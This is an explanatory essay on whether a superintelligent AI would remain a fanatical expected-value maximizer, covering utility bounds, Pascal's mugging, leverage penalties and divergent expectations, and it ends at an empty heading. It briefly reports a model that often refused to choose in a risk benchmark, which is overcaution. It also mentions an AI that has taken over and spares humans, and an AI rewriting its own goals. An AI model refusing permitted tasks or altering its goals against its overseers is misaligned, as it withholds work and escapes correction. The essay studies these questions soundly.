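# Whether a reflective superintelligence would keep fanatical expected-value maximization

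## What a fanatical expected-value maximizer is, and why a superintelligence might be one

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will bring about. The standard rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and take the option with the highest total. The rule gives sensible advice about everyday risks, such as whether to insure a house. Its advice gets strange when an option offers a tiny chance of enormous value, because a large enough prize can make up for any chance, however small. Philosophers call the willingness to follow the rule even in such cases "fanaticism".

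A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, might be fanatical. If so, anyone able to make a wild enough promise could exploit it, a problem called Pascal's mugging. Many of its options would have no well-defined expected value, and some of its choices would violate principles that seem to be minimum requirements for rational choice. It would presumably notice these problems, and it might be able to rewrite itself. Whether it would then make itself less fanatical depends heavily on its initial values and on the standard it uses to judge the change.

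### Utility, and one choice for three agents

A utility function is a numerical scale of how good each outcome is for an agent. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + …

An agent's utilities are determined by its preferences between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1. If the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. Utility is therefore different from a quantity of money or happiness, and an agent can get twice as much of something it likes but gain much less than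 twice the utility.

A utility function is bounded if it has a maximum and a minimum that no outcome's utility can pass, and unbounded if it lacks one or both. The maximum limits how good a prize can be, and the minimum limits how bad a threatened outcome can be.

Suppose an AI likes paperclips, the stock example of an arbitrary goal. It can choose either 100 paperclips for sure or a one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹⁵ paperclips and otherwise nothing. The gamble yields 10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁹ = 1,000,000 paperclips on average, ten thousand times as many as the sure option. The AI's choice depends on how its utility grows with the number of paperclips, x.

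| Utility of x paperclips | 100 for sure | The gamble | Prize needed at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | 100 | 1,000,000 | more than 10¹¹ |
| ln(1 + x) (logarithmic) | 4.6 | 0.000000035 | a number with about two billion digits |
| x / (x + 1000) (ceiling of 1) | 0.09 | just under 0.000000001 | none is large enough |

The linear agent gambles, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. The logarithmic agent declines and might seem cautious, but it would accept if the prize were absurdly large, though still finite. Only the agent with a ceiling can refuse no matter how large the prize is. If getting nothing has utility 0 and the ceiling is M, a gamble with probability p of winning is worth at most p × M, so the agent prefers a sure good worth u whenever p is smaller than u/M.

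Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* defines fanaticism as the view that, for every finite good and every positive probability, there is some other finite good such that getting it with that probability is better than getting the first good for certain. Because this must hold for every good and every probability, taking one long shot, or even a hundred, doesn't make an agent a fanatic. Kowalczyk notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first used the term for a claim about infinite goods. The newer definition involves only finite goods, and both the linear and the logarithmic agent meet it.

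*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) distinguishes expected value from expected utility. Value is how good an outcome is, measured in units such as happy lives or, for the AI above, paperclips. Utility can be any function that rises with value, including one that flattens out. An expected-value maximizer's utility is linear in value, so it is a fanatic if value has no upper limit, while an expected-utility maximizer may or may not be one, depending on its utility function.

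### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires

The usual reason for expecting a very capable agent to maximize expected utility is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes come with known probabilities, and it starts from four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, even if only to find them equally good.
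- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays true after mixing the same third thing into both, in the same proportion.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if they rank options by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, as long as its choices match this ranking.

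Philosophers dispute every one of these axioms, but there is at least a practical argument for transitivity. Suppose an agent will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a small fee to swap C for A. It ends up with A again, minus the fee, and a trader can repeat the cycle. Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump, and it would be odd for a superintelligence to leave itself open to one.

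None of this makes utility unbounded. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, there are only finitely many outcomes, so one is best, one is worst, and utility is bounded above and below. With infinitely many outcomes, the axioms allow unbounded utility but don't require it. All three agents in the table satisfy the axioms when they choose between lotteries with finitely many prizes.

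Continuity and fanaticism are different conditions, though both involve trading a sure thing for a chance of something better. Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some probability makes a gamble between the best and the worst exactly as good as getting the middle one for sure. Fanaticism requires that, for any probability, however small, some outcome is good enough to make that chance of it better than the sure thing. Both the linear agent and the agent with a ceiling satisfy continuity. For the linear agent, a chance of 10¹⁵ paperclips is exactly as good as a sure 100 when the chance is one in ten trillion, while for the agent with a ceiling the chance has to be about 9 percent.

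The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, which derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences, imply that utility is bounded. Savage did not know this when he wrote them, and Peter Fishburn proved it later, as the online essay *utility need not be bounded* recounts. The essay treats the result as a defect in how the axioms handle infinite gambles, and its revised axioms allow both bounded and unbounded utility. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, had already removed the restriction by adding a condition. A rational agent can therefore have unbounded utility under some of these systems but not others, and none of them requires it.

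The original theorem also does not show that an agent maximizes expected utility over lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes, as the post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out. Unbounded utility causes its worst problems in those lotteries.

### From instrumental rationality to fanaticism

In *Fanaticism in AI*, from a student research project at Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative, Jake argues that superintelligences will be fanatical because they will follow instrumental rationality, and any agent that follows it will be fanatical. Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing means to one's ends, whatever the ends are, and Jake roughly equates it with maximizing expected utility. For the claim that superintelligences will have it, Jake relies on Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and on the role of means-ends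 reasoning in training AI systems.

That claim is plausible enough, but the other premise is the argument's weak point. Jake writes that maximizing expected utility leads to fanaticism "given the right conditions", and the condition that matters is a utility function with no upper bound. Jake's own description of fanaticism as a form of "unbounded utility maximization" includes this condition, but the premise omits it. With the condition restored, the argument also needs the claim that a superintelligence's utility function will have no upper bound. Instrumental rationality cannot establish that, because an agent's skill at making paperclips doesn't determine how much it values each additional one.

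A commenter on the post argued, roughly, that it should have concluded that superintelligent AIs will either have bounded utility or be fanatical, without assuming that they will share human intuitions about which is less palatable. Jake agreed that both were possible and guessed that fanaticism would be more common, but admitted that the guess was unsubstantiated. Jake resisted bounds because an imposed bound tends to look arbitrary and because rejecting fanaticism has bad theoretical consequences, which Wilkinson sets out. Neither reason helps much in predicting what an AI will prefer. Arbitrariness is a problem for a designer who has to choose a bound, but an AI that already has one simply has those preferences. Wilkinson's arguments are about which options are better, so they would affect what an AI does only if it revised its preferences in response to philosophical arguments.

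Jake also suggests that AIs are more likely than humans to be fanatical because they will know the probabilities more accurately. An example from Kowalczyk gives this some support. He imagines a reliable expert who reports that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, or 1.25 lives in expectation. With a margin of error of 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true expectation could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives, so a sensible person might well hesitate to choose the donation over saving one life for sure. An AI with more precise estimates would lose that reason to hesitate. But this strengthens the case for fanaticism only if the AI already values lives, or paperclips, without an upper limit.

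### Would the utility have a ceiling?

Some goals could give a superintelligence utility that rises without limit as its resources grow. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers a misaligned AI, one whose goals its developers did not intend, that tries to maximize the expected number of paperclips. If twice the resources make twice the paperclips, and the last paperclip counts for as much as the first, then utility rises in proportion to resources. Utility can also rise without limit under benevolent goals. Wilkinson's main example is totalism, the view that an outcome's value rises without limit as the total value of the lives in it rises. An AI that faithfully maximized expected value on that view would be as fanatical as the paperclip maximizer.

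Even if the reachable universe is finite, which would limit the number of paperclips, the AI still has unbounded prizes to consider unless it is certain of that limit. Its utility function covers everything it thinks possible, including a physics with no limit on resources if it gives that even slight credence.

Other goals have an upper limit on how well they can be achieved. An AI that aims to prove a particular theorem, or to keep a power station running for a century, can get close to complete success, and a natural scale for such a goal runs from 0 to 1. The AI could still be harmful, because it might use a great many resources to raise its certainty of success from 99.9 percent to 99.99 percent. But it would never give up a good chance of success for a one-in-a-billion chance of any outcome.

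Developers might also deliberately put a ceiling on an AI's utility. Forethought recommends training AIs to prefer, for example, a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, using a target utility function that levels off as wealth grows. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training a model's general character can produce this kind of risk aversion without training it on the test format. No one can safely train on the highest stakes, so the caution would have to generalize to them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) studies this, and Forethought describes the results as substantial but imperfect generalization from low stakes to astronomically high ones. The results are encouraging for deals with AIs, but they are weaker evidence of a ceiling, because an agent with logarithmic utility,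 which has no ceiling, would also turn down many gambles that a linear agent would take.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about current models. The researchers offered each model a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens, which has an expected value of 10, and found the sure amount at which the model switched. For OpenAI's full-size models, this switching point rose from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.49 with GPT-5.6, which counts as perfectly risk neutral because the test uses whole tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models increasingly just compute the expected value. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception because it was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

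The test cannot really confirm the apparent trend towards the linear agent, because the agent with a ceiling in the table above would value the same gamble at 9.9 tokens and give the same answers as GPT-5.6. Larger sums are more informative. All four frontier models in the comparison became more cautious as the expected value rose from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 went from risk neutrality to giving up about 8 percent of the expected value for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up about 10 percent to 24 percent. All these bets had even odds, so they don't show how the models treat a one-in-a-billion chance.

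It seems reasonable, then, to treat a fanatical superintelligence as a live possibility and not as something that follows from intelligence.

### What such an agent could change

An agent self-modifies when it changes its own goals, decision rule or commitments, or builds a successor with different ones. An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to change its goals or decision rule after examining them. Fanaticism might be reflectively stable despite its oddities, since a paperclip maximizer would presumably judge a proposed change by how many paperclips it would yield. Forethought thinks the bounded preferences it recommends are stable too.

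If the linear agent wanted to stop giving up its 100 paperclips, it could change its utility function, for instance to the one with a ceiling. It would still maximize expected utility and still prefer more paperclips to fewer whenever both outcomes were certain, but it would take less risk to get more of them.

Or the agent could keep the linear utility function but treat very small probabilities, say those below one in a million, as zero. The gamble is then worth nothing, and the agent keeps its 100 paperclips. But this breaks the continuity axiom, so the agent no longer maximizes expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The value of a chance at 10¹⁵ paperclips jumps from zero to a billion paperclips when its probability reaches one in a million, so no probability makes it exactly as good as having 100.

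The agent could also keep its values and its handling of probability and change only its commitments about how to act. It might commit to never paying strangers who make enormous promises, because a reputation for paying attracts more of them. A fanatical agent can do this and remain fully fanatical if the policy has higher expected utility, so a refusal to pay does not show that an agent has stopped being a fanatic.

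Commitments may matter even between agents that never meet. In acausal trade, agents that cannot communicate still cooperate, each acting on its prediction of what the other does. In acausal sparing, an AI that had taken over would leave humans alive because it expected a reward from distant agents or from whoever might be simulating its world.

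## A stranger who promises more than the agent can doubt

Pascal's mugging is a variant of Pascal's wager with finite stakes. The wager is a seventeenth-century argument that even a slight chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it prudent to believe in God. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The universe doesn't contain enough matter to write that number out. The threat could be real only if our world were a computer simulation and the stranger had access to the machine running it, which is very hard to believe but not quite impossible.

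In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at one in a thousand, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal still declines, because he doubts that the man has that much money. The mugger then says that he has magical powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which comes to 100 in expectation, and the wallet is worth only one happy day to Pascal. Because Pascal values every happy day equally, he hands over the wallet.

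The mugger gets Pascal to name a probability before revealing the prize. A more careful agent would wait to hear the prize and then lower its estimate, as Pascal did when the mugger offered 20,000 livres. The mugging is a serious problem only if the estimate can't fall as fast as the prize grows.

### Why doubt falls behind

One formal version of Occam's razor gives a hypothesis a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that specifies it. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits starts at about one in a million. This prior can offset some very large promises. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky considers a stranger who offers to save a googol lives, or 10¹⁰⁰. The stranger's claim requires a higher universe and a simulator willing to make such offers, and might well take more than 332 bits to specify. Since 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the offer might be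 worth less than one life in expectation.

But suppose the stranger offers a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of a googol. A very short program can compute a googolplex, so the story is hardly any longer than before. For the prior to shrink as fast as the number of lives grows, the story would have to take something like a googol bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

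The arrows in Yudkowsky's original number widen the gap further. 3↑3 is ordinary exponentiation and equals 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. Each further arrow might add a few bits to the program, making the story ten or a hundred times less probable, while the number of lives grows by a factor too large to write out in digits.

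Yudkowsky objects that Bostrom's promise is too small to outweigh an agent's doubt, since he would assign a probability below 1 in 10¹⁸ to a random person controlling a simulation. He seems right about Bostrom's numbers, but that doesn't help a fanatical agent much, because a stranger whose first offer is too small can easily name a bigger one.

Yudkowsky's 2007 post was about AI from the start. A person would probably laugh and keep the five dollars without being able to say what was wrong with the argument. An AI that chose purely by adding up probabilities and utilities would have no separate sense of absurdity to overrule the result.

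### A million payments

Suppose a stranger asks an agent with linear utility for 5 units and promises 10³⁰ in return. The agent hears the whole promise, makes every allowance for how absurd it is, and ends up with a credence of 10⁻²⁰. Its expected gain from paying is

10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ − 5 = 10¹⁰ − 5,

or about ten billion units. The stranger could have asked for a great deal more, since the agent would pay anything up to ten billion. The online essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives some idea of what this could mean in practice: the mugger might demand a lifelong disciple, or help with bombing buildings.

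Suppose a million strangers make the same offer, one after another, and the agent pays them all, spending 5 million units in total. The chance that even one of them delivers is at most 10⁶ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁴, or one in a hundred trillion, so the agent will almost certainly get nothing back. Yet the series has an expected gain of about 10¹⁶ units, so the agent would approve of the whole series as well as each payment.

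It need not learn better from experience either. If it thinks each stranger has a separate 10⁻²⁰ chance of being honest, a million disappointments are exactly what it predicted. (One stranger who came back every day without delivering would lose credibility, but he could set a later delivery date or raise the promise.)

The agent would have to make about 10²⁰ payments, totalling 5 × 10²⁰ units, before it could expect a single win. It therefore can't rely on the common defence of expected-value reasoning, that gains and losses average out over many bets.

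*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes the repeated mugging as an apparent money pump, which the mugger can use until the agent has no money left. But a money pump leaves the agent worse off for certain, while this series leaves a one-in-a-hundred-trillion chance that the agent comes out about 10³⁰ units ahead.

| | Loses in every outcome | Almost certainly loses | Loses on average |
|---|---|---|---|
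| Swapping A for B, B for C, and paying to get A back | yes | yes | yes |
| An ordinary lottery ticket, for an agent that values money linearly | no | yes | yes |
| A million payments to strangers | no | yes | no |

An agent that accepts a sure loss of something it wants is making a mistake by its own standards. An expected-utility maximizer also makes a mistake by its own standards when it accepts a bet that lowers its expected utility. But accepting an almost certain loss need not be a mistake in either sense. Homeowners do this when they buy fire insurance, since they will almost certainly pay more in premiums than they get back.

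The mugger exploits the agent in the sense that he knows he is lying, which the agent doesn't, and given what he knows, the agent's loss is certain. But a sensible buyer can also lose money to a dishonest car dealer, and this doesn't show that the buyer's preferences are incoherent. The fanatical agent is peculiar because it pays even though it already thinks the stranger is almost certainly a fraud, so distrust doesn't protect it.

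So I don't think the agent has been exploited by its own standards. The series is a mistake only under a standard that judges choices by how they will almost certainly turn out, and a pure expected-value maximizer has no such standard. Even if it had lost 5 million units, it would not see the loss as a reason to rewrite itself.

### Refusing in order to deter

The agent might still commit to refusing, to protect its reputation, if that policy had higher expected utility. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 post worried that anyone could manipulate a payer by naming big enough numbers, and that the world would become intolerable once word got around. But the agent would lose very little to fraudsters compared with what it hopes to gain.

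Suppose each original stranger attracts a thousand imitators who have no chance of delivering, and the agent can't tell them apart from him. Its credence in any one claimant falls about a thousandfold, to 10⁻²³, but each payment of 5 units still has an expected return of about ten million. Paying would stop being worthwhile only if each original had about two billion imitators.

Deterrence can work if the agent's budget is limited and it has something better to spend it on. Suppose it has 5 million units, enough for a million payments. Those payments are worth about 10¹⁶ units in expectation without imitators, and about 10¹³ with a thousand imitators per original. If the agent could instead spend the money on a project worth 10¹⁴, the imitators would make a policy of refusing everyone better than a policy of paying. If paying imitators doesn't displace anything more valuable, the expected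 gain covers the losses and the agent keeps paying.

Threats are a little different, because a commitment to refuse might discourage threats from people who could carry them out. At these stakes the five dollars hardly matter, and the agent should choose whichever policy makes the catastrophe less likely. That could easily be refusal, but the agent would then be refusing because of a tiny difference in the probability of a far-fetched disaster, which is the kind of consideration that critics of fanaticism want it to ignore.

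The budget doesn't make the agent any more moderate either. In the example, the rival project returned 20 million units for every unit spent, and it is hard to think of an ordinary project that does. An agent that could turn each unit into ten by building another factory would still prefer the mugger, who offers two billion in expectation. An option would probably need an extreme prize to beat his offer, such as a search for unknown physics with a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of yielding 10⁴⁰ units. The agent would then turn down every stranger's offer and look sensible, while spending everything it had on the search.

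The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) asks for a pint in a pub, using realistic estimates of how everyday actions could, with minuscule probability, affect the long-term future of humanity. This argument doesn't depend on magic, so an agent that disbelieves every claim about other dimensions still has to deal with possibilities like these.

### Rewards for keeping the wallet

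Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that Pascal has overlooked the possibility that some other being will give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for keeping his wallet. The mugger has drawn attention to one fantastic possibility, but Pascal has no reason to think it more likely than the opposite one, so the two cancel out. They add that the demand itself is evidence against the mugger, since a being with such powers would hardly need a wallet.

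This is a good reason to doubt that paying is the better bet. But it doesn't free the agent from extreme possibilities, because the chances of reward for paying and for refusing have to cancel almost exactly. In the example with 10³⁰ units, the agent would pay if the chance of a reward for paying exceeded the chance of an equal reward for refusing by more than five parts in ten billion. With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, the tolerance is too small to write down. *Pascal's Muggle* objects that the stranger's words are bound to favour one possibility at least slightly, and that nothing in probability theory makes the difference vanish.

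If Hiller and Hasan are right that the demand counts against the mugger, the difference might favour refusal. The agent would then keep its wallet, but for the sake of the imaginary benefactor.

Hiller and Hasan's Pascal also tries to lower his credence as the promise grows. He gives a promise of x happy days a probability of 1 in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000), so that no promise has an expected value of more than a millionth of a day. The mugger responds that, for any promise of x days, 2ˣ colleagues are silently making the same promise. Pascal can counter this with a function that falls faster, but he has to admit that he chose it only to keep his wallet.

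### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason for lowering the probability in proportion to the stakes. If one person decides the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position. Before looking at any evidence, an agent should therefore give itself at most about a 1/N chance of being that person. Yudkowsky calls this a "leverage penalty" because it applies to hypotheses that give one agent enormous influence.

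If the stranger promises to save 10³⁰ lives, the penalty lowers the prior to about 10⁻³⁰, so the offer is worth at most one life, and less once the agent accounts for how far-fetched the rest of the story is. Promising more lives doesn't make the offer worth more, because the probability falls as fast as the number rises.

Hanson's reasoning needs some adjustment for a paperclip maximizer. It relies on the possibility that an agent could have been one of the N people whose fate someone else decides, and an agent could hardly have been one of N paperclips. *Pascal's Muggle* replaces the people with points in a network of causes and effects. Very few points can have a unique influence on a vast number of others, whether or not any of them are conscious.

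The penalty must also let the agent change its mind when it sees strong evidence. Yudkowsky imagines that the stranger, after a first refusal, tears open the sky to reveal himself at a keyboard. An agent that started with odds of one in a googolplex would need about a googol bits of evidence to believe him. No one's senses can supply that many, so the agent would have to keep insisting that the stranger was lying. It would also have to reject a simple, well-confirmed theory of dark energy if the theory implied that our descendants could create a googolplex of people, since that would give people today too much influence.

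Smaller numbers cause no such difficulty. Yudkowsky estimates that the future could hold about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that the prior probability of being one of the early humans on whom that future depends is about 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence can overcome that prior, and looking around a room provides more than enough. This partly answers an objection in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* that the penalty would make people absurdly pessimistic about affecting future generations by acting on global warming.

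Yudkowsky calculated that the agent might pay the stranger who tears open the sky after all. If that spectacle is a billion times more likely when the stranger's story is true, the probability of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives rises from 1/3↑↑↑3 to a billion times that, and the expected gain is a billion lives. The agent responds to the strength of the evidence and ignores the size of the promise. Yudkowsky was uneasy about an agent that hands over money while almost certain that it will do no good, and thought a person would sensibly conclude that the original prior had been wrong. He also wanted to keep the complexity penalty, partly because the leverage penalty alone would still value every such promise at about one life. He called the combination of the two penalties his best current idea but considered the problem far from solved.

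*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a forum post, defends penalties like this as the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger, though it concedes that they would still permit some long-shot gambles. The penalty would protect a superintelligence that already had such a prior, but one without it would see no advantage in adopting it, since by its current estimates it would give up ten billion units each time it refused.

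Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objects that enormous stakes don't require anyone to have unusual influence. If there can be a universe in which 3↑↑↑3 people depend on one decision, there can also be one in which 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations all reason alike and all decide whether to eat a sandwich. If an agent counts the others' matching choices as consequences of its own, its decision about the sandwich has vast stakes, and the leverage penalty doesn't apply because nobody is in a special position. The agent could avoid this conclusion by being almost certain that the universe is smaller than that, but Christiano sees no good reason for such certainty. He guesses that such universes are perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than ours, a trivial factor next to 3↑↑↑3.

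He does think large universes make one kind of fanaticism less tempting. They would contain a great many people who wrongly believed that everything depended on them, and the combined harm from their mistakes would be comparable to what was at stake in the decision that really mattered. An agent that took this into account would want ordinary evidence before acting as though its own decision were that one.

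Alex Mennen argues against the leverage penalty by considering policies instead of single choices. In his example, there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of an agent, and one of them meets a genuine mugger who will kill all the others unless it pays. Because the copies all follow the same policy, the probability that any particular copy is the one he approaches doesn't matter. The hypothesis is far-fetched, but the leverage argument gives no reason to put its probability as low as 1/3↑↑↑3, so a policy of paying seems to have higher expected value than a policy of refusing.

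Critics replied that the agent should also consider a much more likely universe with just as many copies but no genuine muggers, where a policy of paying would cost an enormous number of copies five dollars each. That seems to make refusal better. In *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Mennen answers with a universe of (3↑↑↑3)² copies, of which 3↑↑↑3 meet genuine muggers. The critics can respond with an equally large universe full of frauds, and so on without end. Mennen compares this to the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, whose running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Whether the agent should pay depends on which universe it considers last, and if its utility is linear in the number of people, it has no principled place to stop.

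## A prior under which every option's expected value diverges

Mennen's series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … came from an argument about muggers, but such sums can arise without a mugger. In 2007, the mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that if an agent gives every computable hypothesis nonzero probability and its utility is unbounded, the expected utility of each of its possible actions does not converge to a finite number.

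### Keeping every explanation

The prior that gives an n-bit hypothesis a probability of 2⁻ⁿ is part of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Each hypothesis is a computer program that outputs a stream of observations. The agent starts with all such programs, weighted by this prior, then discards the ones that contradict what it has seen and averages the predictions of the rest by weight. In *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, Hutter (2003) describes this as combining Occam's razor with Epicurus' principle of multiple explanations, which is to keep every explanation that fits the evidence. In any world whose laws a computer could calculate, the agent's predictions quickly become accurate.

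No machine can run the method exactly. But AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a general agent, uses an interactive version of it, and a superintelligence might well approximate something similar.

The method never drops a hypothesis just because it is silly. One program might output ordinary days forever, while a slightly longer one outputs the same days until next Tuesday and then a googolplex of paperclips. Everything the agent has seen fits both programs equally well, so the second keeps its small positive probability.

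### Payoffs that outgrow doubt

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, treats the world as an unknown function that takes the agent's action, a number, as input and returns a number that determines the agent's utility. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results it has seen so far. Each of these probabilities must also have a computable lower bound, which the simplicity prior provides. If the utility function is computable too, the expected utility of an untried action converges if and only if the utility function is bounded.

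The proof compares how fast payoffs grow with how fast probabilities fall. For a numbered list of all programs, let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the action in question. No computable function can stay above B forever. If one did, a program could find its own number in the list, calculate the function at that number and output a larger value, so B would exceed the function there.

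The reciprocals of the lower limits on the probabilities form a computable function, so the payoffs exceed them infinitely often. Each time, the payoff multiplied by its probability is at least 1. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size does not converge.

Kaarel Hänni's notes, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, contain a more concrete version, for an agent that values happy lives in proportion to their number. The program has five steps:

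1. Output every observation the agent has made so far, copied in full.
2. Define a routine that simulates one long, happy life.
3. Set m to some whole number.
4. Calculate m↑↑↑m.
5. Run the routine that many times.

Everything in the program except m takes a fixed number of bits, C, which is huge because of the first step. Writing down m takes about log₂ m more bits. The program's prior probability is therefore about 2⁻ᶜ/m, and it contributes about 2⁻ᶜ × (m↑↑↑m)/m lives to the expectation. If C is a trillion, the program with m = 3 has a payoff of 3↑↑↑3 lives and contributes far more than 2 to the power of a trillion lives to the expectation, and each larger m contributes more.

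Logarithmic utility doesn't prevent the divergence, because taking a logarithm removes only about one 3 from the tower of exponents. Experience doesn't prevent it either, because the program is built to agree with every past observation. Its share of the probability can only rise as the agent discards other programs.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result from single actions to the policies of an agent that keeps acting and observing. If a computable utility function is unbounded only above, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If it is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

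This version assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc considers perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper. A paperclip maximizer might care about paperclips it will never see, but its expected values would probably still diverge, because Hänni's program puts the valuable things into the world itself. De Blanc also points out that some uncomputable utility functions avoid the divergence. For instance, an agent could value the complexity of its perceptions. Although short programs can easily produce a great many paperclips, they can't produce very complex perceptions.

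The original AIXI avoids the problem because it maximizes a discounted sum of bounded rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalizes AIXI to any continuous utility function, meaning one whose value can be determined to any desired precision from a long enough initial stretch of history. Because the paper builds histories from a finite set of actions and percepts, every continuous utility function has a maximum and a minimum, so this much wider class of agents also has bounded utility.

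### Where the agent stops counting

Suppose, for example, that an option's outcome depends on which of many hypotheses is true. Hypothesis k has probability 2⁻ᵏ, and the outcome is worth 3ᵏ if k is odd and −3ᵏ if k is even.

| k | Probability | Utility | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −9 | −2.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 27 | 3.38 | 2.63 |
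| 4 | 1/16 | −81 | −5.06 | −2.44 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 243 | 7.59 | 5.16 |
| 6 | 1/64 | −729 | −11.39 | −6.23 |

An agent that stopped after 13 hypotheses would value the option at about 117 and give up a sure 100 units for it. If it stopped after 14, it would value the option at about −175 and give up something to avoid it. The gap widens as the agent considers more hypotheses, with totals of about −1,995 after 20 and 2,993 after 21.

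Fixing an order for the hypotheses, such as from simplest to most complex, would not stop the swings. The order would also be partly arbitrary, because which of two programs is shorter can depend on the programming language.

### The Pasadena game

An expectation can fail to exist even when the contributions shrink towards zero. Nover and Hájek, in *Vexing expectations* (2004), introduced the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n units when n is even. The chance of needing n tosses is 2⁻ⁿ, so the contributions are

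1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Added in that order, they approach about 0.69. If the player instead counts two losses after every win (1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …), the total is half as large, about 0.35, although the terms are the same. Other orders can give any total, including plus or minus infinity. Rearranging a list of prizes doesn't change the game, so there is no good reason to treat any of these totals as its expected value. *Perplexing expectations* (Hájek and Nover 2006) concludes that the standard preference axioms leave the game's value open, and suggests that further axioms might settle it.

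The problem spreads to any option with some chance of leading to a Pasadena game. Suppose an option pays 100 units but has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to the game instead. Its expectation would have to be a billionth of the game's expectation plus slightly less than 100. Dividing every term of the game's series by a billion doesn't help, because reordering the smaller terms can still produce any total.

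Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that if there is any chance that someone will one day play a Pasadena game with moral value at stake, even choosing one breakfast cereal over another has no expected value. An agent therefore can't even call the two choices equally good. Wilkinson allows that a person might reasonably claim to know that no one will ever play such a game, and so give it probability zero. An agent with Solomonoff's prior can't give it probability zero, because a short program with access to random bits can carry out the game's coin tosses and deliver its prizes.

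Wilkinson's second argument uses a model of the future rather than a strange game. In the model, civilization spreads through an expanding universe in clusters that eventually drift too far apart to affect one another. Each cluster may found new ones or die out. If clusters multiply at least as fast as they die out, the expected total number of years they survive is infinite. If those years could be good or bad on the whole, the expected value of the future is undefined. The model is speculative, but if an agent gives it any credence at all, the agent's expected value for the future is also undefined.

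### Keeping its goals or rewriting them

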